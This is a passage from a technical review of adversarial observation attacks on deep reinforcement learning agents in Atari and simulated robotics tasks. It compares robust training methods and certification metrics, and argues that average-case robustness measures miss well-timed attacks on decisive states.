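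Separating the two influences would require attacking a trained agent in a game where perfect play is known and computing V* − Q* for each wrong action. No published attack study appears to have done this, but other studies have compared trained networks with correct play. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compares AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, with perfect play in every legal tic-tac-toe position, and finds that the network's policy isn't optimal without a search of future moves. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports a chess position where the network LCZero gives a probability of 50.4% to a losing move although another move wins, with no attacker involved.

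## How much comes from the trained policy?

In Breakout, Qu and colleagues needed six perturbed frames against a DQN agent and 27 against a PPO2 agent, although the game's rules are the same for both. To find out what training contributes, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change the policy. Training can affect both how easily a perturbation changes the agent's action and how well the agent plays afterwards.

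### Maps of an agent's choices

Kos and Song mapped what their Pong agent would do if one frame looked slightly different. They picked two directions for changing the pixels of the original image x: d₁, the direction of a fast gradient sign perturbation, and d₂, a random direction at right angles to it. They then gave the network x + u·d₁ + v·d₂ for many values of u and v, and coloured each point by the action the agent chose.

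The map is a patchwork of actions, so a small change to the image can change the agent's action. Kos and Song drew the same kind of map for two retrained agents, one trained on images with random noise and the other on perturbed images. Both maps looked even more fragmented than the original. Several of Pong's six actions do the same thing, but the patchwork remained after Kos and Song merged the duplicates into "up", "down" and "stay".

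Despite this, the retrained agents withstood the fast gradient sign attack better, even when the perturbations were larger than those in training. One reason may be the way Kos and Song drew the maps. An A3C agent draws its actions at random, so they sampled seven actions at each point and plotted the most common. Where two actions are almost equally likely, which one gets plotted is close to random, so the map looks speckled even if the probabilities change smoothly.

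The choice of action in this frame may also have mattered little. On the unaltered image, the original agent and the agent retrained on noise both moved down, while the agent retrained on perturbed images stayed still, yet all three played well. The maps suggest that perturbations in many directions can flip the action in a state, but they cover only one frame and don't show whether this is also true of decisive states.

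### The same game after robust training

Robust training gives a cleaner comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents with an added penalty. For a state s in which the agent prefers action a*, the penalty is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)], −c },

where B(s) is the set of images the attacker may show and c is a small positive constant. The inner maximum finds the image on which a rival action comes closest to overtaking a*, or overtakes it by most. Training pushes this number down until a* leads by at least c on every allowed image.

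Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, compared such agents with ordinary ones and with agents trained by a method of their own. They attacked every step, using ten gradient steps to compute each perturbation. The robust agents had trained against perturbations of up to 1/255. These are the average Pong scores:

| Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
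|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| Standard A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.9 |
| DQN with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| DQN with the penalty of Oikarinen and colleagues | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Under a perturbation of one grey level, the standard DQN agent loses every point and both robust DQN agents win every point. A wrong move as the ball arrives still loses the point after robust training, but a perturbation of this size no longer changes the agent's move at those moments. The agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty loses nearly every point once the perturbation is large enough, so it must still reach decisive states.

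Even if an attack fails on every step, a better perturbation may exist at a few of them. But for this agent, Oikarinen and colleagues proved that practically every action in their test games would stay the same under perturbations of size 1/255, which also rules out few-step attacks of that size in those games.

Training on attacked images wasn't enough by itself to protect an agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent with half of the frames attacked, and it scored only 10.1 in normal games and still fell to −21 under attack. Kos and Song's retrained agents did better, but against the weaker fast gradient sign attack.

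The penalty used by Oikarinen and colleagues comes closer to protecting decisive states specifically. It is based on the range of Q estimates each action could have under any allowed perturbation. When another action's range overlaps the preferred action's, or comes too close to it, the penalty is the size of the overlap multiplied by the gap between the two actions' unperturbed Q estimates, which is the network's own estimate of the action loss. Training therefore gives little weight to states where the actions are almost equally good, and more to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

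The standard A3C agent also kept all its points at 3/255, even though it had no robust training. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they didn't test separately. Its network has layers that reduce the effect of small changes to the input, and its training involved more randomness, so it copes better with an occasional random action. The second reason concerns how well the agent recovers from a bad action rather than how easily an attack can change its choice of action. The researchers also calculated a pessimistic score by assuming the agent would take a bad action wherever they couldn't prove it would avoid one. The A3C agent scores −21 on this measure even at 1/255, so a stronger attack might still beat it.

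The protection can carry over to levels the agent did not see in training. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of Fruitbot, a game that generates its levels automatically, and tested them on the full range of levels. At a perturbation size of 5/255, the standard agent's score fell from 26.1 to 8.5, while the robust agent's stayed at about 26.

### Robots that differ in how well they hold up

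For robots, robust training can also remove a weakness without changing the task. Sun and colleagues disrupted InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, by perturbing two steps. Zhang and colleagues attacked every step of the same task with an ε of 0.3. A standard DDPG agent's score fell from the maximum of 1,000 to 92, while one of their robust versions still scored 1,000. An attacker who could move the cart directly could presumably still topple the pole.

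Some standard policies seem robust. In HalfCheetah, Oikarinen and colleagues' standard PPO agent scored 5,566 without an attack, 5,179 at ε = 0.075 (a 7% loss), and 1,484 at ε = 0.15. The standard agents for Hopper and Walker2d lost 44% and 65% at ε = 0.075. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that HalfCheetah is naturally robust. A forgiving task would explain this, since a HalfCheetah episode continues after a fall.

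But the attack they used may have been too weak to show this, because it only pushes the agent's action away from its usual one. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack on a standard Walker2d agent at an ε of 0.05, its score fell only from 4,620 to 4,469. They then tried an attack that learns Q-values for the agent and steers it towards actions with low Q-values, which reduced the score to 914. A HalfCheetah agent that loses little score under the first kind of attack could still be vulnerable to the second.

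The Walker2d results also show how much two policies can differ on one task. The agent that Zhang and colleagues tested lost 3% of its return under the action-pushing attack at 0.05, while Oikarinen and colleagues' standard agent lost 46% under the same attack at 0.0375. Both groups used the same PPO code, although Oikarinen and colleagues trained for about twice as long. The rules of the task can't explain the gap, but luck in training may, because each figure comes from a single agent.

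### What robust training costs

Some forms of robust training make agents perform much worse when nobody attacks them. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared standard training with training against the strongest attacker the method could find, then attacked each agent in six ways. The table shows the average return without an attack and under the most damaging of the six.

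| Task | Standard, no attack | Robust, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Robust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

The robust agents earned 32% to 72% less return than normal. Some of their robustness may come from moving differently rather than processing observations more reliably. A HalfCheetah agent that earns 1,412 points runs far more slowly than one that earns 5,048, and a slow gait may pass through fewer states where a wrong action does much harm.

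Li and colleagues argue that this loss of performance is avoidable. If the allowed perturbations never change which action is best, some policy is optimal both with and without an attacker. Training against a very strong attacker doesn't find it because training gets stuck at one of many policies that are robust but score poorly and that no small adjustment improves. They propose varying the attacker's strength during training, which they found consistently better than always using the strongest attacker.

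Penalties on changed actions seem to lower the normal return less than training against a strong attacker does, and sometimes they raise it. In Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot, Zhang and colleagues' penalty raised the normal return from 5,271 to 6,624. In HalfCheetah, though, Oikarinen and colleagues found that the same penalty lowered it by 25% and their own lowered it by 15%.

Robust agents may also adapt less well to other changes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2023 study by Ezgi Korkmaz as showing that certified robust training limits how well policies generalise. But Oikarinen and colleagues' robust agents scored the same as standard ones on new Fruitbot and Coinrun levels with no attack. New levels are only one kind of change, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

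Robust training also protects only against the perturbations it assumes, which don't include the generated images that Sun and colleagues used to remove pedestrians from a driver's view. A second version of their attack shows the driver an invented sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing. A perfect driver who saw only that sequence would keep going too, so the crash is weak evidence of the policy's sensitivity, and training it to ignore small changes wouldn't help.

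### What happens after the mistake

A policy may fail after one error because the error was fatal, or because the policy can't play from the unfamiliar state it reaches. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured something close to this by moving a simulated robot very slightly at the start of an episode and letting the agent continue without further interference.

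The perturbations changed the robot's true state, not the agent's observation. But perturbing one observation has a similar effect one step later. The agent takes a slightly different action, which leaves the robot's body in a slightly different position, and the agent's later observations are accurate.

In one example, an agent trained with SAC, a method for continuous actions, controlled a two-legged walker. Young and Pugeault tilted the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps, its movements and rewards had clearly diverged from those of the undisturbed walker.

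To measure how fast such differences grow, they estimated the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

λ₁ = lim (1/t) · ln(|s_t − ŝ_t| / |s_0 − ŝ_0|),

where s and ŝ are the states of two runs that start almost identically. The limit is for a vanishingly small initial difference and a long time t. If λ₁ is negative, the runs come back together. If it is positive, the gap grows exponentially until it is as large as the system allows. Young and Pugeault call the system chaotic when the gap grows but both runs stay within the same bounded region.

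They tested agents trained with SAC, TD3 (a relative of DDPG) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment. All three methods produced chaotic behaviour in the walking and running tasks. In simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole, SAC and TD3 agents corrected small disturbances, while Dreamer V3 agents were mildly chaotic. For Dreamer V3 in the walking task, λ₁ was 0.161. Read as a rate per step, this means the gap doubles about every four steps and grows from 0.0001 to 1 in about 57.

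Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos to the trained controllers, because λ₁ was zero in every task when the controller did nothing. That comparison is weak for the walker, which presumably collapses and lies still if it takes no action. An upright body could be much harder for any controller to stabilise.

Better evidence comes from retraining Dreamer V3 on the same tasks. Young and Pugeault had the agent imagine three possible futures from each state and added a penalty when those futures differed. In the standing task, this cut λ₁ from 0.169 to 0.065 and barely changed the reward, which went from 973 to 962. Much of the instability in that task therefore came from the policy. Chaos remained in six of the seven tasks, where λ₁ stayed positive. When every observation had random noise, the penalty improved the agent's returns in four of six tasks and made little difference in the other two.

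A walker can take its steps at different moments and still walk well, so a changed path doesn't always lower the return. In Young and Pugeault's SAC example, the agent did well on average, but some sizes of initial nudge led to a much lower total reward. They suggest that an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly nudging the agent towards its worst paths, though they didn't test this.

If a tiny disturbance at almost any step can start a bad episode, vulnerability is less concentrated than the few-step attacks suggest. But to choose a harmful disturbance, the attacker must predict its effect many steps ahead, and in a chaotic system small prediction errors grow as fast as the disturbance's effect. A disturbance chosen without such a prediction might help the agent as easily as harm it. In a noisy environment, the expected loss from a tiny disturbance could therefore be close to zero even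 though every path is unpredictable.

These experiments show that trained agents often fail to return to their original path, but not how often a failed episode was still winnable. Measuring that would require a better player to take over after the mistake.

### One perturbation for every state

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, offers a different view of where policies are sensitive. Korkmaz computed a perturbation for one random state and added it to every state of another episode. This should have little effect if a policy's weaknesses are specific to a few states.

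The table shows the damage to DQN-type agents on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action in every state. The perturbations come from a method that tends to change fewer pixels by larger amounts, and the random noise has the same overall size as these perturbations.

| Game | New perturbation for each state | One from a random state | One from a different game | Random noise |
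|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.045 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |

A single reused perturbation often did more harm than a new one for each state. Korkmaz explains that it keeps pushing the agent towards the same action. In JamesBond, this stops the agent from jumping far enough over obstacles, and in CrazyClimber, the agent gets stuck in one position. But the results depend on how the perturbation is made. With Carlini and Wagner's method, the reused perturbation scored only 0.118 in BankHeist and 0.019 in JamesBond.

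Korkmaz concludes that the sensitivity comes from the training environments, which contain patterns that are useful for choosing actions but easy to disturb. If so, the sensitivity isn't specific to a few states or to one badly trained policy. Alternatively, networks with similar designs and training may share the same weaknesses whatever game they learn. Korkmaz found consistent results across several variants of DQN, but these variants are too similar to rule out this explanation.

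Perturbations computed on standard agents also worked on agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' robust method. In Pong, the damage was 1.0 with a perturbation from the same game and 0.659 with one from CrazyClimber. These results and the perfect scores at 1/255 can both hold because Korkmaz limited the perturbation's total length (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), not the largest change to any one value. Adding one grey level to every value in a stack of four 84 by 84 images gives a length of about 0.66. A perturbation of the same length could also change a single value by two-thirds of its full range, which is far outside what the robust agents had trained against.

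An agent can be sensitive to perturbations in many states even if only a few of those states account for most of the lost reward. Korkmaz perturbed every step, so the results show that one perturbation can change the agent's action in many states, but not that each change lost much reward. If a perturbation can change the action in almost every state, the danger of perturbing a given step depends mainly on how much reward a wrong action there would lose. A reusable perturbation would also make it easier to attack only a few steps, because the attacker could prepare it in advance and would only have to choose when to apply it.

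### Does memory dilute a brief perturbation?

A world-model agent's internal memory can carry the effect of a brief perturbation into later decisions. It could also weaken that effect, because it holds evidence from earlier, accurate images.

*ARB4WM* compares attack schedules on Dreamer-style agents in four control tasks. Its score is the agent's return, scaled so that the maximum is 1 and averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.12 (about 31 grey levels). The table shows this score for two of the agents, averaged over the benchmark's five optimised attacks and excluding random noise.

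| Frames perturbed | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every 2nd | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every 4th | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every 6th | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The agents scored about 0.96 and 0.95 with random noise on every sixth frame, which serves as a rough baseline. If each perturbation did the same harm, the drop from this baseline would be proportional to the number of frames perturbed. That held for perturbing every second frame, which did about half as much damage as perturbing all of them. But perturbing every fourth frame did only about 6% to 10% of the full damage, rather than 25%, and perturbing every sixth frame did 2% to 5%, rather than 17%.

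These results favour dilution. ARB4WM suggests that accurate images partly correct the agent's memory if enough of them arrive between perturbations. But the robot's body could produce the same pattern, since one wrong push on a heavy limb may matter little if the next three are right. Comparing the agent with one that has no memory would help separate the two explanations.

Perturbing the first half of an episode did more damage than perturbing the second. The researchers take this as a sign that early errors stay in memory after the attack ends. But early interference can also leave the robot on the floor or far from its target, and recovering takes time even if its memory is accurate.

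Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *CIVA* that memory weakens isolated perturbations. They attacked Dreamer V3 agents with an ε of 24/255, perturbing every frame from step 200 onwards. They first collected 600 perturbations that lowered the agent's estimate of V. They then extracted 32 shared directions from these, out of a possible 12,288, and used those directions to build all later perturbations.

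This attack reduced the Pong score from 21 to 3 and the return in a walking task from 952 to 704, a drop of 26%. A version that searched all the pixels afresh for each frame cut the walking return by only 13%, and one that used 32 random directions cut it by 7%. As in Korkmaz's experiments, a few shared directions worked across many states, this time in an agent with a memory.

This study's evidence for dilution is less direct. Wang and colleagues smoothed their perturbations over time, but removing the smoothing slightly increased the damage, to 27%. Their attack may outperform the frame-by-frame attack because it searches more efficiently rather than because it influences the agent's memory more steadily.

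Neither study chose its moments according to what was at stake, so the results don't show how memory affects a well-timed attack.

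## What do average-case robustness metrics miss?

Published tests of a policy's robustness usually report an average. Some researchers report the action certification rate (ACR), the share of steps at which they can prove that no perturbation of a given size would change the policy's action. Others report the mean return over episodes under a particular attack, or the mean return when random noise is added to the observations. A policy can do well on all three measures and still have a very low worst-case return, which is its return under the most damaging sequence of allowed perturbations.

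### Certified at 99% of steps and beaten 21–0

An unattacked game of Pong lasted about 2,500 steps in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a researcher certifies an agent's action at 99% of those steps, giving an ACR of 0.99. A perturbation might still change the action at the other 25. If one of these steps falls in each rally, just as the ball reaches the paddle, and a wrong move there loses the point, an attacker needs only 21 of them to win the game 21–0, so the worst-case return is −21. If each point takes two wrong moves, as in Sun and colleagues' attack, the attacker needs 42 such steps, and an ACR of 0.98 leaves 50 uncertified.

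A low rate can be just as misleading. In the gate task, where one step is fatal and the other 99 don't matter, an agent certified only at the fatal step has an ACR of 0.01 but can't lose any return.

Timing explains the gap. An attacker that perturbs 25 random steps in the Pong example hits an uncertified step 0.25 times per game on average, while an attacker that knows where the uncertified steps are can hit one every time.

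The rate also covers only the states the agent visits during the test. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that changing one early action can push the agent onto an entirely different path, where the old certificates no longer apply. The exception is a rate of exactly 1 in a deterministic game. No action on the path can change, so the agent never leaves the path and its return can't fall.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the ACR, justify their robust training with a bound that depends on the worst state rather than the average one. They prove that an attacker can lower the value of any state by at most

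2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max · D,

where R_max is the size of the largest single reward and D is the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities in any state, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a DQN agent, D is 1 as soon as one action can change in one state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is about 19,800 times R_max, but no attack can lower a discounted return by more than 200 times R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 1% in every state, and an ACR of 0.99 doesn't establish that.

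For simulated robots with continuous actions, the ACR isn't much use at all, because almost any perturbation changes the action slightly.

### Playing the worst action an attacker might cause

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two measures that come closer to the worst-case return. Both use the guaranteed range of each action's score at a given ε, as does their robust training. An action counts as possible if the top of its range is at least as high as the bottom of every other action's range.

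The absolute worst-case reward is the lowest return over every sequence of possible actions. If the game and the policy have no randomness, the true worst-case return can't be lower than this. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so the researchers also defined a greedy worst-case reward, which follows a single sequence:

1. Compute the range of each action's score in the current state.
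2. Keep the actions that are possible under the rule above.
3. Take the one with the lowest unperturbed score.
4. Add the reward, move to the next state and repeat until the episode ends.

The absolute measure includes the action sequence that the greedy method follows, so the greedy result can be higher than the absolute one but not lower. For example, the lowest-scoring action might lose one point and lead to a safe state, while another loses nothing at first but leads to a state where the next mistake loses ten. The greedy method takes the first action and reports a loss of one point, missing the possible loss of ten.

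To see how often this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy and absolute measures in Freeway, a game in which the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. They checked whether the agent would score its first point within 80 steps. The measures agreed in every episode at three perturbation sizes. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and in the remaining three the greedy measure wrongly indicated that the agent would score. The ACR matched the absolute measure less closely than the greedy measure did.

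This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one agent crossing one road. In a full game, an early detour has much more time to affect the outcome, so the greedy measure could miss more.

The table shows results for five kinds of agent at ε = 1/255, averaged over 20 episodes. SA-DQN is the DQN agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and the robust DQN and A3C agents are from Oikarinen and colleagues. The standard attack perturbs every step.

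| Game | Agent | No attack | Standard attack | Greedy worst case | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 0.602 |
| RoadRunner | Robust A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,885 | 0.923 |
| RoadRunner | Robust DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 0.994 |
| BankHeist | Robust A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 852 | 0.718 |
| BankHeist | Standard A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1.000 |
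| Pong | Robust A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0.755 |
| Pong | Standard A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0 |
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | 0 |

In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scores very well under the standard attack, but its greedy worst-case score is zero. The robust A3C agent in BankHeist has an action certification rate (ACR) only slightly higher than that of SA-DQN in RoadRunner, yet it keeps 82% of its score in the greedy worst case. In Pong, the robust A3C agent keeps its full score even though a quarter of its actions are uncertified.

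### When the bounds are too loose

The score of −21 for the standard A3C agent in Pong may be far too pessimistic. Oikarinen and colleagues compute the range of possible values one layer at a time, allowing every unit in a layer to take its most extreme value even if no single image could push them all there at once. The errors build up across layers, and for a network without robust training the final ranges can be so wide that almost every action counts as possible.

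An ACR of 0 means that the method couldn't rule out a change of action at any step. If the ranges are wide enough to allow every action, the greedy procedure plays the agent's lowest-ranked action at every step, and any competent agent would lose at Pong that way. A real attack on the standard DQN agent produces the same −21, so that figure is right, but for the standard A3C agent we know only that the worst-case return lies between −21 and 21, the full range of Pong scores.

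The same caution applies to SA-DQN's zero in RoadRunner. The standard attack shows that its worst-case return is at most about 44,300, and the score can't go below zero, so the two measurements together barely narrow down the worst-case return. Training with these ranges also narrows them, which may favour Oikarinen and colleagues' own agents over equally robust ones.

One remedy is to design the network so that tight ranges are easy to compute. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) built such a network in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*. No action's score can change by more than the largest change to any input value, so a perturbation of size ε can narrow the gap between the top two scores by at most 2ε. If the gap is larger than that, the perturbation cannot change the chosen action. Their agents had an ACR above 0.996 in all four Atari games they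 tested.

The ACR figures that Nie and colleagues collected for other agents also show that it ranks them poorly against stronger attacks. In Pong, SA-DQN has the highest possible ACR, 1, at a perturbation of 1/255, but its score falls to −19.8 at 5/255. The robust A3C agent has an ACR of 0.755 and still scores 21 at 5/255. In RoadRunner, WocaR-DQN has an ACR of 0.984 and falls from 44,156 points to 3,490 at 5/255, while the robust A3C agent, with an ACR of 0.923, keeps 31,545 of its 34,825 points. These results don't contradict the ACR, because a certificate at one perturbation size doesn't cover larger ones. But a reader who chose the agent with the higher ACR would have picked the less robust one at 5/255 in both games.

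### Why uncertified steps are often harmless

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, measured how large a perturbation each state can withstand. They added random noise to 10,000 copies of the agent's observation and averaged the network's Q estimates over them. The average changes only gradually as the image changes, so it yields a guarantee. The action can't change as long as the perturbation's total length is below the certified radius,

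r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averaged Q estimates, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The radius is small when the two best actions have nearly equal Q estimates. If those estimates are roughly right, swapping one action for the other loses very little reward, which is the idea behind Farahmand's action gap. Switching the policy to a worse action takes a larger perturbation, so a small one may be able to cause only the nearly harmless swap.

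In Pong, the radius rose and fell with each rally. It was low while the ball flew towards the opponent, increased once the opponent hit it back, and rose quickly as the ball approached the agent's paddle. It dropped sharply when the opponent missed and the ball left the screen. Wu and colleagues found similar cycles for all the training methods they tested in Pong. This probably explains how the robust A3C agent can have so many uncertified steps and lose nothing, since most of them may come when the ball is far away.

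A larger radius near the paddle means that those states are harder to attack than the others, not that the agent is safe there. Small, well-timed perturbations still beat standard agents in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

### What a mean return hides

A mean over episodes can hide a few severe losses. An agent that wins 95% of its Pong games 21–0 and loses the rest 0–21 has a mean return of 18.9. An agent that wins every game 21–2 has a mean return of 19, which is nearly the same, but almost nobody would consider the two agents equally reliable.

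Oikarinen and colleagues' results contain a possible example. In RoadRunner, the standard attack at 1/255 lowered the standard A3C agent's mean score by only 10%, from 34,420 to 31,040, but the standard error rose from 604 to 2,173. With 20 episodes, this implies that the standard deviation rose from about 2,700 points to 9,700. Some episodes probably went very badly while most were barely affected, although the paper doesn't report individual scores.

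The mean return under attack also depends on the attack used. A better attack could make it much lower, and Oikarinen and colleagues' attack sometimes raised the return slightly.

### Why it is hard to certify a return

If every action on the agent's path is certified, the return is too. If one isn't, certifying the return requires working out what happens after each action the attacker could cause at that step. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, there are up to m^n trajectories. For the Pong agent with 25 uncertified steps, that is about 850 billion trajectories if three actions are possible at each step and about 3 × 10^19 if all six are. The new trajectories may also contain uncertified steps that the original path didn't.

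The real number can be much smaller because different sequences of actions often lead to the same state. Wu and colleagues use this in a search that starts from one fixed state, follows every action that a perturbation of a given size could cause, and records the lowest return it finds. The search stores the states it has explored and abandons branches that can't lower the minimum. Even so, they limited it to 200 steps in Atari and ten in both CartPole and a highway-driving task, and some runs took four to five days. In Pong, they could guarantee a return above zero only for a narrow range of small perturbations.

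The search's statistical guarantee also weakens as the number of states an attacker could exploit grows. Each certified radius comes from random samples and has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with N such states the guaranteed confidence in the final result is 0.95^N, which is below 50% when N is 14. N could be large because the search is meant to cover an attacker who perturbs every step, though Wu and colleagues argue that it is usually small because real attackers can perturb only a few. The actual error rate is probably much lower than this formula allows, because the 5% limit is conservative.

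They also offer a cheaper guarantee that needs no search. The agent plays many episodes with random noise added to its observations, and the bound concerns a chosen percentile of the returns. If an attacker may add a perturbation of length ε at each of H steps, the p-th percentile under attack is at least as high as the unattacked percentile

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

This guarantee weakens quickly in long episodes. Over 500 steps, with ε only a tenth of σ, the guaranteed median return is the 1.3rd percentile of the unattacked returns. Wu and colleagues add that the method doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts during the episode.

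### One budget for the whole episode

An attacker who picks a few moments doesn't need an allowance at every step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker a single budget B for the episode, to divide between steps as it likes:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where ‖δ_t‖ is the length of the perturbation at step t. The attacker can adapt as the episode unfolds. When it alters a frame, the alteration stays in the agent's stack for the next few decisions, but the attacker pays for it only once.

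The defence is to add random noise with standard deviation σ to each new observation. If the noisy agent reaches some target, such as winning a point, with probability p when nobody attacks, it still reaches the target under any allowed attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

With p = 0.99, the guarantee is 0.91 when B equals σ, 0.63 when B is twice σ, and 0.25 when B is three times σ. The guarantee doesn't require the agent's individual actions to stay the same, so one uncertified step no longer invalidates the whole certificate.

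In the proof's worst case, the attacker uses its entire budget on one input value at the first step. In at least one game, this attack does as much damage as the formula allows, so nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the game. The certificate therefore treats every task as if the whole return could depend on a single observation, so it can't be used to distinguish an agent with one decisive state from an agent with hundreds or none.

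This may be why the certificates don't scale to long games. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of Pong that ends after one point, usually in about 100 steps, and report that the method does worse in a full game. When p falls from 0.99 to 0.91 in the short version, the guaranteed loss is 0.08 points. If the probability of a 21–0 win fell by the same amount in a full game, another 8% of games could end 0–21, for an average loss of about 3.5 points. But a budget just large enough to spoil one rally would lose the agent only one point.

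The budget also covers only very small changes when a perturbation spreads over the whole image. Adding one grey level to every pixel of an 84 by 84 image gives a perturbation of length 0.33, and doing this to six images uses a budget of 0.81. To guarantee the 0.91 above, σ would also have to be 0.81, or about 206 grey levels out of 255, and an agent could hardly play Pong through that much noise.

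Kumar and colleagues guaranteed a minimum return for agents defended with noise, against any attack within a set budget. In one-point Pong and CartPole, this minimum was higher than the return of undefended agents under an actual attack that used its budget only at steps with a large gap between Q estimates. When they attacked the defended agents, the damage was much smaller than the guarantee allows, and they couldn't tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

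*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this approach to other ways of measuring the budget. In one of its CartPole experiments, the budget is the number of actions the attacker may change. Of these certificates, this one is the closest to covering the few-step attacks, although CartPole has only two actions and the attacker changes them directly instead of altering what the agent sees.

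### Certificates that penalise risk

All of these guarantees for the mean return share the mean's indifference to rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published certificates in September 2026 for a measure that penalises variable returns:

(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return and β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β means a larger penalty. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared standard and robust training.)

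How much difference this makes depends on β. An agent that earns a return of 1 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.99. The measure is 0.986 with β = −0.6 but 0.46 with β = −10. In Lunar Lander, Li and colleagues certified policies with values of β between 0 and −0.6, after rescaling the rewards. If the rescaled returns lie between 0 and 1, failing completely in one episode out of a hundred would barely lower the measure, even at their strictest setting of β = −0.6.

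They derive the new certificates by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, reasoning that its effects carry through the rest of the episode. The certificates may well cover later attacks too, because Kumar and colleagues proved for their own budget that such an attacker is the worst case. That coverage matters because the most damaging moment to attack is often in the middle of the episode.

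Li and colleagues also trained policies with different values of β. Moderately risk-averse training usually gave higher guarantees than ordinary training, even for the plain mean, and the difference was clearest at large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the guarantee improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and worsened at −0.8.

At large budgets, the gains from risk-averse training may come more from improving the policy's worst episodes than from making it more resistant to perturbations. The noise in Lunar Lander had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the budgets ran up to 1. By the paper's formula for one type of budget, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can already replace 95% of the probability distribution of the first observation. At that budget and above, the guarantee is close to the worst return the noisy policy ever gets, with or without an attacker.

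A machine-maintenance task suggests how the training helps. Repairing a machine costs 2 before it is badly worn and 5 at the final stage of wear. The risk-averse policy repairs earlier, so it is less likely to put off a repair when its reading of a badly worn machine is slightly wrong. It avoids some of the states where a mistake would be expensive, but it makes more repairs. With too much risk aversion, the extra repairs cost more than they save.

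### Where averages are the right measure

An average is the right measure for faults that occur at random. If a sensor glitches with the same small probability at every step, whatever the agent is doing, the expected loss is roughly that probability times the sum of the losses a glitch would cause at each step. A few decisive states contribute to the expected loss only in proportion to how often a glitch hits them.

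The worst case would mislead someone worried about random glitches. A well-timed attack made the DQN agents lose every game of Pong, but occasional random actions and randomly timed perturbations took only a few points a game from them.

An average over all steps is reliable only if faults are unrelated to the state. If a low sun blinds a camera mostly at one bend in the road, and a wrong turn there is fatal, the average greatly understates the danger, even without an attacker.

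### What a robustness report should contain

The most useful single result would be a plot of return against the number of perturbed steps, with one curve for the best-timed attack available and another for random timing, both using the same attack method and ε. Both curves are needed to distinguish the gate, tightrope and piecework agents. With ten forced mistakes, for example, the gate agent's return is 0 with good timing and 0.90 with random timing, while the tightrope agent's is 0 and the piecework agent's is 0.90 with either timing.

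The horizontal axis should show the number of perturbed steps per episode rather than a percentage, and it should be clear whether an altered frame stays in the agent's stack.

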